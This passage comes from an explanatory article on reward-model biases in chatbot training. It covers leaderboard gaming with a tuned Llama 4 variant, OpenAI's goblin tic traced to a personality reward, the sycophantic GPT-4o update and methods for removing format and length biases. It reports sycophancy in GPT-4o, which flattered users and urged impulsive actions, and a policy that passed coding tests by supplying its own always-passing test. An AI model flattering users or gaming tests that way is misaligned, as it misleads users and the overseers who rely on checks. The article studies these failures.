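LMArena also tested the released model. It ranked 32nd on April 11, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews notes that it was behind several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

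Meta said it experiments with many variants and had optimized this one "for conversationality". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta had misread its policy and should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its rules. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the results "fake" because Meta had not released the model that earned them.

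Formatting may account for only part of the 30-place gap, because the two versions also differed in length and tone, and perhaps in content. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the company tuned the experimental version, so the style can't be attributed to a particular algorithm. A fairer test would also have had people vote on copies of the experimental version's answers with the lists, bold text and emoticons removed.

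### The Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy of April 30, 2026, addresses the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a listing based on early access must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena takes the listing down until it can test the model again.

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. It gives them the results privately and shares conversation data to help them improve their models. It also lets them choose the system prompt, a standing instruction they could use to request more lists.

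Picking the highest-scoring of many variants rewards luck as well as quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique published in 2025, estimated that this could raise a model's score by more than 100 points. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a variant that won because users liked its lists.

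Style control is meant to deal with that, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists it as the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026. The search leaderboard is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the maintainers switched it back to the ordinary calculation in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 they added corrections for two other biases, including one towards the answer on the left in some contests.

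Arena has a separate leaderboard for factual accuracy, which combines votes with checks on more than two million claims. Arena says the default weight of 25 percent for accuracy is enough to keep unreliable models from the top. However, its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that users have to switch this ranking on.

Arena has also started to use its own reward model, AutoEval, which its *Product Changelog* dates to July 30, 2026. AutoEval is trained on millions of votes and ranks a new model in under an hour. Arena tested a version trained on data up to the end of April 2026 on models released later, and its ranking correlated with the vote-based ranking at more than 0.98.

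Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full evaluation. A developer who did this with variants of one chatbot would be using an actual reward model to run best-of-n over models. The 0.98 correlation is encouraging, but it comes from models released before AutoEval's public launch. The correlation could be lower among variants that developers chose for their high AutoEval scores.

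### Whether a taste for formatting is an error

Users may simply like formatted answers, and a judge may be right to reward them. Numbered lists help readers find their place, and bold labels help them skip to the part they need. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more structured version nearly as often as reward models did. Real users also cast the votes that ranked the chatty version of Maverick second. On this view, researchers who call the preference for lists a bias are replacing users' judgement with their own, and style control makes a leaderboard worse by removing something its voters value. LMSYS itself accepts that people care about presentation as well as content.

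Users presumably welcome some of the formatting that training adds. The Arena weights suggest that voters care little about bold text or lists once length is taken into account, but the weights average over prompts where a list helps and prompts where it gets in the way.

The objection fails because optimizing for even an accurate measure of average taste can produce bad results. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer the formatted version of an answer and 40 percent prefer the plain one. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy under a perfectly fitted reward model would format 94 percent of its answers, up from 20 percent in the reference model, so the 40 percent who prefer plain text would rarely get it.

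Even a system that can't tell users apart can do better than formatting nearly everything, because the prompt often contains a clue about what the user wants. Someone asking how to comfort a grieving friend, for example, probably doesn't want a list. Arena's experience with search shows that the effect of style changes with the task. In describing AutoEval, Arena also says that different users value different qualities and that their expectations change over time. A fixed bonus for lists doesn't account for these differences.

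Votes also provide little evidence about how users would judge amounts of formatting they have rarely seen. Users may prefer three bold phrases to none and still dislike thirty. A reward model can then overrate heavy formatting, just as it can overrate length. Zhang and colleagues answer the objection similarly, arguing that online training can greatly amplify even an intrinsic human preference for formatting.

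The more serious problem is that people vote on what they can see. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A user who votes for a polished but false answer does prefer it, but would presumably change the vote on learning of the error. Chat models that act as judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

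A bonus for formatting is therefore a mistake when it applies regardless of the task and the amount of formatting, or when it can make up for a false statement.

#### What style control cannot separate

Style control doesn't identify that error, because good answers may also be longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

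Suppose chatbot A checks its work, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than chatbot B's. Users prefer A 57 percent of the time, a lead of 0.30 in log-odds. Style control attributes 0.249 of that lead to length, worth about 43 points on the usual Elo scale, which leaves A almost level with B. The correction is fair if users were impressed by length alone. If they voted for A because it made fewer mistakes, the correction removes most of a lead that A deserved, yet the votes and lengths could be identical in both cases.

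The correction can also be too weak, because it misses flattery, a confident tone, and anything else that persuades voters without changing the measured features. The later correction for sentiment covers some of this, but Arena warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, which would show how much each affects users' votes. To learn whether formatting also helps users, researchers would have to measure something other than votes, such as whether readers can find a fact in the answer or follow its instructions correctly.

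## How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's chatbots began repeatedly comparing things to goblins and gremlins. Researchers can count bold text and lists because they already suspect that reward models favour them, but nobody had thought to count mentions of these creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, traces the habit to a reward for playful style.

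### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

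The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes complaints that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. This setting added a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

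Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Counting one mention per response, the rate for Nerdy responses relative to all others was

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

So a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as other responses to mention a goblin. The true ratio would be lower if Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word.

A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some goblins without any special training, but it can't easily explain why the same personality mentioned them far more often in one model than in another. OpenAI published a chart of the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. These figures from it appear in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*:

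| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +453% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |

Mentions fell slightly or hardly changed under the other two personalities, Efficient and Professional.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. They would have dropped even if the model's underlying habit had not weakened. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about 66 percent.

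GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired that setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) posted on April 28, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo, it appeared twice in the prompt, and people found it in Codex's public code before OpenAI explained it.

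### Finding the reward responsible

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, and several reward signals may score each one. The company used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out.

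Other developers could copy this audit if they keep the scores from each reward signal separately. For each task, they would calculate

uplift = average reward of answers with the word − average reward of answers without it

and then average the uplift over the tasks in a dataset. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks earn higher rewards than others and some invite more goblins. A request for a fantasy story might do both, which would make the word look profitable even if it had no effect on the score. Repeating the calculation for every reward signal shows which of them consistently favours the word.

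The Nerdy reward had a positive uplift in 76.2 percent of the datasets in OpenAI's audit. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller number can give a percentage that rounds to 76.2. If positive and negative uplift were equally likely and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3 percent of the time. With more datasets, the probability of a result this high would be even lower.

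The percentage measures how consistent the preference was, but not how large. Even a small preference may have been enough to influence the model. In the experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden preference passed to the trained model through the judge's scores. The part of the reward that carried the preference made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. When the researchers removed that part in two of their setups, the transfer disappeared.

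OpenAI's comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness of the answers containing it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the word could have had a positive uplift just by appearing in livelier answers. Scoring minimal pairs would separate the two explanations. One version of an answer would say "a little goblin in your code", and an otherwise identical version would say "a little bug in your code". *BiasReducer* describes controlled rewrites of this kind, which raise or lower a single attribute of an answer.

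Training makes the word "goblin" more common whether the reward favors the word itself or playfulness in general. The distinction matters much more for fixing the problem, because a reward that favors playfulness in general will keep encouraging other playful tics after the model stops mentioning goblins.

An audit of this kind also requires someone to name the word first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding biases that no one has identified beforehand. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by an open reward model, generated possible explanations for the scores, and filtered those explanations with counterfactual checks. This left six potential ways to exploit the reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. But 50 pairs would probably be too few to turn up a word as rare as "goblin".

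### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading anyway, the company tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

That would happen if training raised the log-odds of the word by about the same amount under every prompt, which for a rare word multiplies its frequency by roughly the same factor. If mentions rose from 0.2 to 2 percent with the Nerdy prompt, they might rise from 0.003 to 0.03 percent without it, and most users would still never see one.

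The chart of released models shows a 40-fold rise for Nerdy and a 1.6-fold rise for the default personality, which doesn't fit such an even spread. The two measurements differ, since one follows a model through training and the other compares the traffic of two products. But even if the habit spread evenly during training, something evidently made the increase very uneven by the time the models reached users.

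An independent experiment suggests that the Nerdy prompt alone might have kept the goblin habit fairly well confined to responses given under that prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instructed a small Qwen model to include the word "goblin" in every answer to 10,000 ordinary requests. They then fine-tuned small open models on the answers that contained the word, using a different system prompt for each run. One of the prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The model trained with it mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others.

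Earlier training could remove most of that protection. These are the rates of goblin mentions, averaged over three training prompts:

| Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

For the model trained with no system prompt, the first column is the rate under the specific prompts that the other runs used. Training with a specific prompt barely affected mentions under other prompts when it came first, but raised them by another 22 points when it followed training with no prompt. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training that changes the default persona affects answers under many prompts, while training a persona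 distant from it mostly affects that persona alone.

Their models learned from examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the other route that OpenAI describes, in which goblins reached the model's ordinary training data. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words, and those words became more common in the answers the model generated during training. OpenAI then used some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce the text it is shown, which made the model even more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

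Online iterative DPO also trains a policy on its own answers, and in those experiments formatting increased from round to round. But the mechanism differs somewhat, because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, has no rejected answers. A model fine-tuned on a random sample of its own ordinary answers should mention goblins about as often as before.

The rate rises only if the fine-tuning examples mention goblins more often than the model's ordinary answers do. This could happen if developers select answers that scored well, or if answers written in one setting become examples for another. Suppose that 10 percent of Nerdy answers mention a goblin and, based on the ratio of 78, about 0.13 percent of other answers do. If one fine-tuning example in 20 were a Nerdy answer with the Nerdy prompt removed, about 0.6 percent of all the examples would mention goblins, nearly five times the ordinary rate.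 OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the examples or which prompts it paired with them.

OpenAI also doesn't name the algorithm, beyond calling it reinforcement learning. The incident is good evidence that a reward for style can produce an unwanted surface feature in a widely used product, but we can't use it to judge whether PPO, online DPO or some other method is more prone to this.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

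A year before the goblin post, a different reward caused OpenAI much more serious trouble. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

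The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI lists this signal as one of several likely causes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

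For example, suppose a flattering answer earns 0.10 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.04. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.06 lower, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem. With any two, it scores 0.02 lower. With all three, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

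*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also said this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes user ratings as an established part of how the company teaches its models, so the new part may have been the separate reward. The statement attributes the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

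The thumbs-up reward came from users, many of whom did reward flattery in the moment, so matching their ratings more closely would not have fixed it. But OpenAI's own staff designed the Nerdy reward, and they did not know that it favoured mentions of creatures. A routine check of that reward might have exposed the goblins early.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy or for goblin mentions. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, the company ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The goblin mentions did not lower any evaluation score or disrupt a training metric, since a goblin in the explanation of a math problem does not make the answer wrong.

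Testing GPT-4o on real users made things worse. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group, and they seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of reporting by *The New York Times*, says that OpenAI compared several candidate updates in this test. According to four employees, users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI was selecting among whole models, as a developer does when choosing a variant for a leaderboard, and scoring them by users' immediate reactions.

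Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length, said before the release that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had reacted favourably, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic. If The Decoder is right, employees had identified the problem before release, and a new sycophancy test would have helped only if managers were willing to act on the results.

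OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. It isn't clear that either change would have stopped the models from mentioning goblins. A tester who sees one goblin may find it charming, as OpenAI says, and the pattern shows only across many conversations. Users and employees who had enough conversations with the models noticed it first.

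*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that tries to find model failures more systematically. Reasoning models examine users' responses to ChatGPT and use them to detect and diagnose failures that laboratory tests missed. The approach should work better for habits that annoy people than for flattery, which many users like.

### Repairs and their critics

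PC Gamer calls the instruction in GPT-5.5's prompt a band-aid that doesn't fix the root cause. This is fair for GPT-5.5, since the instruction doesn't change what the model learned. Instructions can also fail to stop a habit learned through reinforcement learning. In a coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a policy learned to cheat by supplying its own test function, which always passed. It cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to.

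Besides editing a prompt, OpenAI removed what it calls the "goblin-affine reward signal" from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. The "reward signal" could refer to the whole Nerdy reward or only to the part that favoured creatures. Removing the whole reward would also end the pressure toward other playful tics. If OpenAI removed only the part, a different tic could replace the goblin mentions, which is a general risk in fixing one bias at a time. Filtering has a similar limit because it removes only data containing words that someone has thought to list.

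Zhao and colleagues offer a fix that doesn't depend on a list. While training a model under one system prompt, they used a KL penalty to discourage any change in its answers without a system prompt. They tried this with "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which goblin mentions normally spread widely. In the Qwen model, the rate of mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent. A developer could use this method to keep a playful personality without changing the chatbot for other users, but that personality would still mention goblins often.

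Other critics blame how OpenAI develops its models. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes the GPT-4o update as the first of three high-profile failures in the company's alignment training. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies are under pressure to release models quickly and have limited capacity to test them. He said they train models for months with little influence over the result and discover unwanted habits only afterwards. The history of GPT-5.5 supports his claim that companies discover these habits late.

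OpenAI says the goblin investigation produced new tools that let its researchers audit a model's behaviour and fix problems at their root, but it doesn't describe them. To catch the next tic before users do, such tools would have to run the paired comparison on many words that nobody has complained about, which would produce false alarms. With 21 datasets and a threshold of 16 positive results, a search through 10,000 words would flag about 130 by chance. Researchers would also need to look at the size of each uplift and then decide which of the remaining words belong in the answers, as the frogs did.

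## Removing one bias from a reward model

OpenAI could remove the reward that favoured goblins because it was a separate signal. An ordinary reward model's format bias is harder to remove because a single score combines it with everything else the model has learned. Developers can add counterexamples to the training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, or subtract a penalty from the score, as Singhal and colleagues did with length in PPO. They can also give the reward model two outputs, train one to absorb the bias, and then discard that output.

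### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used this design against the preference for long answers. A reward model normally has a single output, or head. Theirs has two that read the same internal representation of an answer, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). During training, the score is the sum of the two, so the usual loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B becomes

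ranking loss = −log σ( [Q(A) + L(A)] − [Q(B) + L(B)] )

This loss alone gives neither head a reason to specialize, since only the sum matters. A correlation loss divides the work between them:

correlation loss = |ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, computed over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's scores have a correlation of 0 with length and the length head's scores have a correlation of 1 with it. Another term penalizes overlap between the two heads' weights. After training, developers discard the length head and use the quality head as the reward model.

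The length head is useful during training even though it is discarded afterwards. If the labels favour long answers, a reward model with one head has to use length to predict them well. With a separate length head to account for that part of the labels, the quality head can learn the rest.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for an ordinary reward model, and a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

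They also trained policies, using PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, they compared policies whose answers had the same average length. Above about 210 tokens, the best policies trained with the quality head beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget and could use length penalties and capped rewards. Eight college students also preferred the policies trained with the quality head at each of three matched lengths.

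The quality head favored longer answers more than the correlation suggests. The preferred answer was the longer one in 66 percent of the test pairs. The quality head scored the preferred answer higher in 82.4 percent of those pairs, but in only 45.4 percent of the pairs where the rejected answer was longer. It therefore gave the longer answer the higher score in about 73 percent of all pairs, compared with about 78 percent for the ordinary reward model.

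The quality head can still prefer longer answers when its scores have near-zero correlation with length, because the correlation covers answers to many different prompts. Essay questions get long answers, while questions about capital cities get short ones. If the quality head gives these long and short answers similar scores on average, the overall correlation can be close to zero even though the head prefers the longer of two essays. Best-of-n and policy training depend on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The correlation loss doesn't directly compare such answers, because it treats the preferred and rejected answers as separate batches.

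People chose the longer answer here two times out of three, so some preference for it is legitimate. The policy results are therefore better evidence for the method than the correlation.

### Rare patterns need different batches

Zhang and colleagues adapted the design to formatting by replacing the token count in the correlation loss with the number of bold words or list items. One head then learns quality and the other learns the format pattern. A coefficient weights the correlation loss relative to the ranking loss.

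Every answer has a length, but Zhang and colleagues report that under 2 percent of answers contain bold text. Even at 2 percent, a batch of 16 answers would contain no bold text about 72 percent of the time. When every count is zero, the counts don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

When a batch contains just one bold answer, the correlation between bold text and the quality score depends only on how far that answer's score is from the batch average. Training brings the correlation to zero by moving that score toward the average, whether the answer is excellent or terrible. The reward model therefore loses information about quality and learns little about bold text.

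Zhang and colleagues' solution was to reorder the data, separating the pairs that contained the pattern from those that didn't. They skipped the correlation loss whenever a batch had no formatted answers. In the other batches, the loss could compare many formatted answers of varying quality.

This table shows the effect on the minimal-pair tests and the four categories of RewardBench. All figures are percentages, and the two-head models use a coefficient of 0.2.

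| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads for bold, ordinary batches | 53.5 | – | 81.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Two heads for bold, reordered | 52.5 | – | 97.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Two heads for bold and lists, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

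Without reordering, the reward model lost almost 17 points on Chat and more than 10 on Chat Hard. Reordering recovered nearly all of the loss and kept the preference for bold text close to 50 percent. With ordinary batches, the same repair for lists, which are far more common than bold text, lowered the Chat score by only about 6 points. This supports the explanation based on rarity.

Zhang and colleagues removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so that a bias toward it could not raise or lower either reward model's score much. On the remaining pairs, the model corrected for both patterns scored about as well overall as the ordinary one, slightly lower on Chat and 4.6 points higher on Reasoning.

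Deleting every pair with a formatted answer removed the bias equally well but lowered scores by about 6 points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of 57 percent of the pairs. That probably explains most of it, but they didn't compare this with deleting the same number of pairs at random. The deleted pairs may also have been unusually informative, because people and chatbots tend to use lists when an answer has several parts.

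The paper names the format head as the one used for evaluation, apparently by mistake. Training makes that head's scores follow the amount of formatting as closely as possible, so it would be unlikely to choose the bold version only half the time. *ODIN* also keeps the quality head.

A more important limitation is that Zhang and colleagues report no policy trained with the repaired reward model. They used it to rank existing chatbots, which had never been optimized against it. The published results for the repaired model also cover only bold text and lists, although the researchers had minimal pairs for emojis, exclamation marks and links too. Those features are worth testing because the OffsetBias reward model's preference for lists grew when researchers removed other biases.

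### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies to see what else changes when developers suppress a single feature. The starting policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter one from the Skywork-V2 series. They used GRPO, the relative of PPO that judges each answer against its group's average. The reward was

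adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 8, an extra hundred tokens lowers a response's score by eight points. The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four policies trained at each value using different random seeds. Each policy trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Average over four seeds | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
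| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence gives no information about correctness. The penalized policies were wrong more often and sounded slightly more confident, and their confidence gave users less help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

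Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed the same, so the policy had apparently kept its knowledge but used it less well when it had to write out an answer. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer under pressure, showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so ordinary preference tuning didn't cause the damage.

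Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias leads optimization to exploit another. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty changed confidence and accuracy as well as length, but it is weaker evidence that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. A policy that writes less may also reason less before answering, which could lower accuracy by itself. The result counts as substitution under either explanation, because the definition requires only that another unwanted feature changes while true quality fails to improve. Adding a penalty on stated confidence would help distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy should recover if overconfidence was responsible.

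The penalty was also severe. Dong and colleagues subtracted one point per thousand characters (roughly 0.4 points per hundred tokens) in iterative DPO and saw no clear change in accuracy. The two reward models score on different scales, so the penalties aren't directly comparable. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models already give wordy answers lower scores, and one of the models they tested is from the Skywork-V2 series. A length penalty may therefore have corrected a bias that was weak or even reversed.

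### Why another feature moves

In the paper's mathematical example, substitution changes the balance between features that tend to occur together. The reward for confidence stays the same, although the name "substitution" suggests that a reward for length turns into a reward for confidence.

Suppose that a reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and real quality, and that only quality matters to users. We can measure each feature in standard deviations from the reference model's average. If the features follow bell curves, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective has a simple form:

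average of feature j = (1/β) × sum over all features k of (weight of k × correlation of j with k)

Rewarding a feature raises its average and also shifts the average of every feature correlated with it. In this invented example, every weight is 0.1 and β is 0.1, so each feature's average is the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, including 1 for itself if it is rewarded. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, so longer answers tend to be more hesitant but somewhat better. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

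| Feature of the tuned policy's answers | Length rewarded | Length reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| True quality | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length shortens the answers, as intended. It also doubles their confidence, because the policy hedged more when it wrote long answers. Quality falls because the longer answers happened to be better.

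If length and confidence were positively correlated, the same repair would reduce both. Whether a repair helps or hurts therefore depends on the reward model and on how features correlate in the policy's answers.

Evidence from real models supports parts of this account. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models underrate correct answers that open with an expression of doubt. Lamparth and colleagues also measured how length relates to sycophancy, using 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post used, other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link with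 length.

The length penalty didn't significantly increase sycophancy in the GRPO runs, though the correlation suggested it might. The runs used different prompts and a different measure of sycophancy, and a correlation in one set of answers may not hold in another. Developers have to measure the side effects of correcting a bias because they can't predict them from known correlations.

### What a fixed test set can't show

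Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a repair by asking whether true quality changed and whether another unwanted feature moved.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature moves | Another unwanted feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

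Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong, or that the feature carried real information about quality. Developers can tell which by applying only part of the correction. If this improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If even a small correction lowers quality, the feature was probably worth rewarding.

The paper's main theorem is that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one with a side effect, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even for scores that use the true quality of every answer, which no real benchmark has. The proof pairs one reward model, one repair and one test set with four different starting policies. As in the example above, the reward model rewards three features, only one of which is real quality. The repair removes the reward for length.

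| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls | Falls | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

The labels "length" and "confidence" are illustrative, since the proof uses abstract features. All four cases have the same test answers, reward model and repair, so every score on the test set is the same. The cases differ only in the correlations in the policy's own answers, and the test set contains no information about those.

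The second and third rows show a weakness in the paper's definitions, which count movement in either direction as redirection. Confidence falls in both rows, so the repair reduces a second bias along with the first. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise in those two cases and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

A fixed test can still be useful despite the theorem. If its answers come from the starting policy, developers who know β can estimate the tuned policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the tuned policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

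Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench also doesn't reflect the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged. But in policy training, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, which lets the policy drift further from the reference model. Repairs to a reward model often change the scale. For example, discarding the format head can shrink or widen the gaps between answers' scores. Best-of-n is unaffected by scale because it uses only the ranking.

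Zhang and colleagues' two-head model has near-even results on minimal pairs, which show that adding bold text or lists no longer reliably raises its score. Its RewardBench results show that it can still rank other answers. Neither test measures what a policy would learn from the model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

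### Published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published repair methods on five reward models, using best-of-n instead of training. One method, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success.

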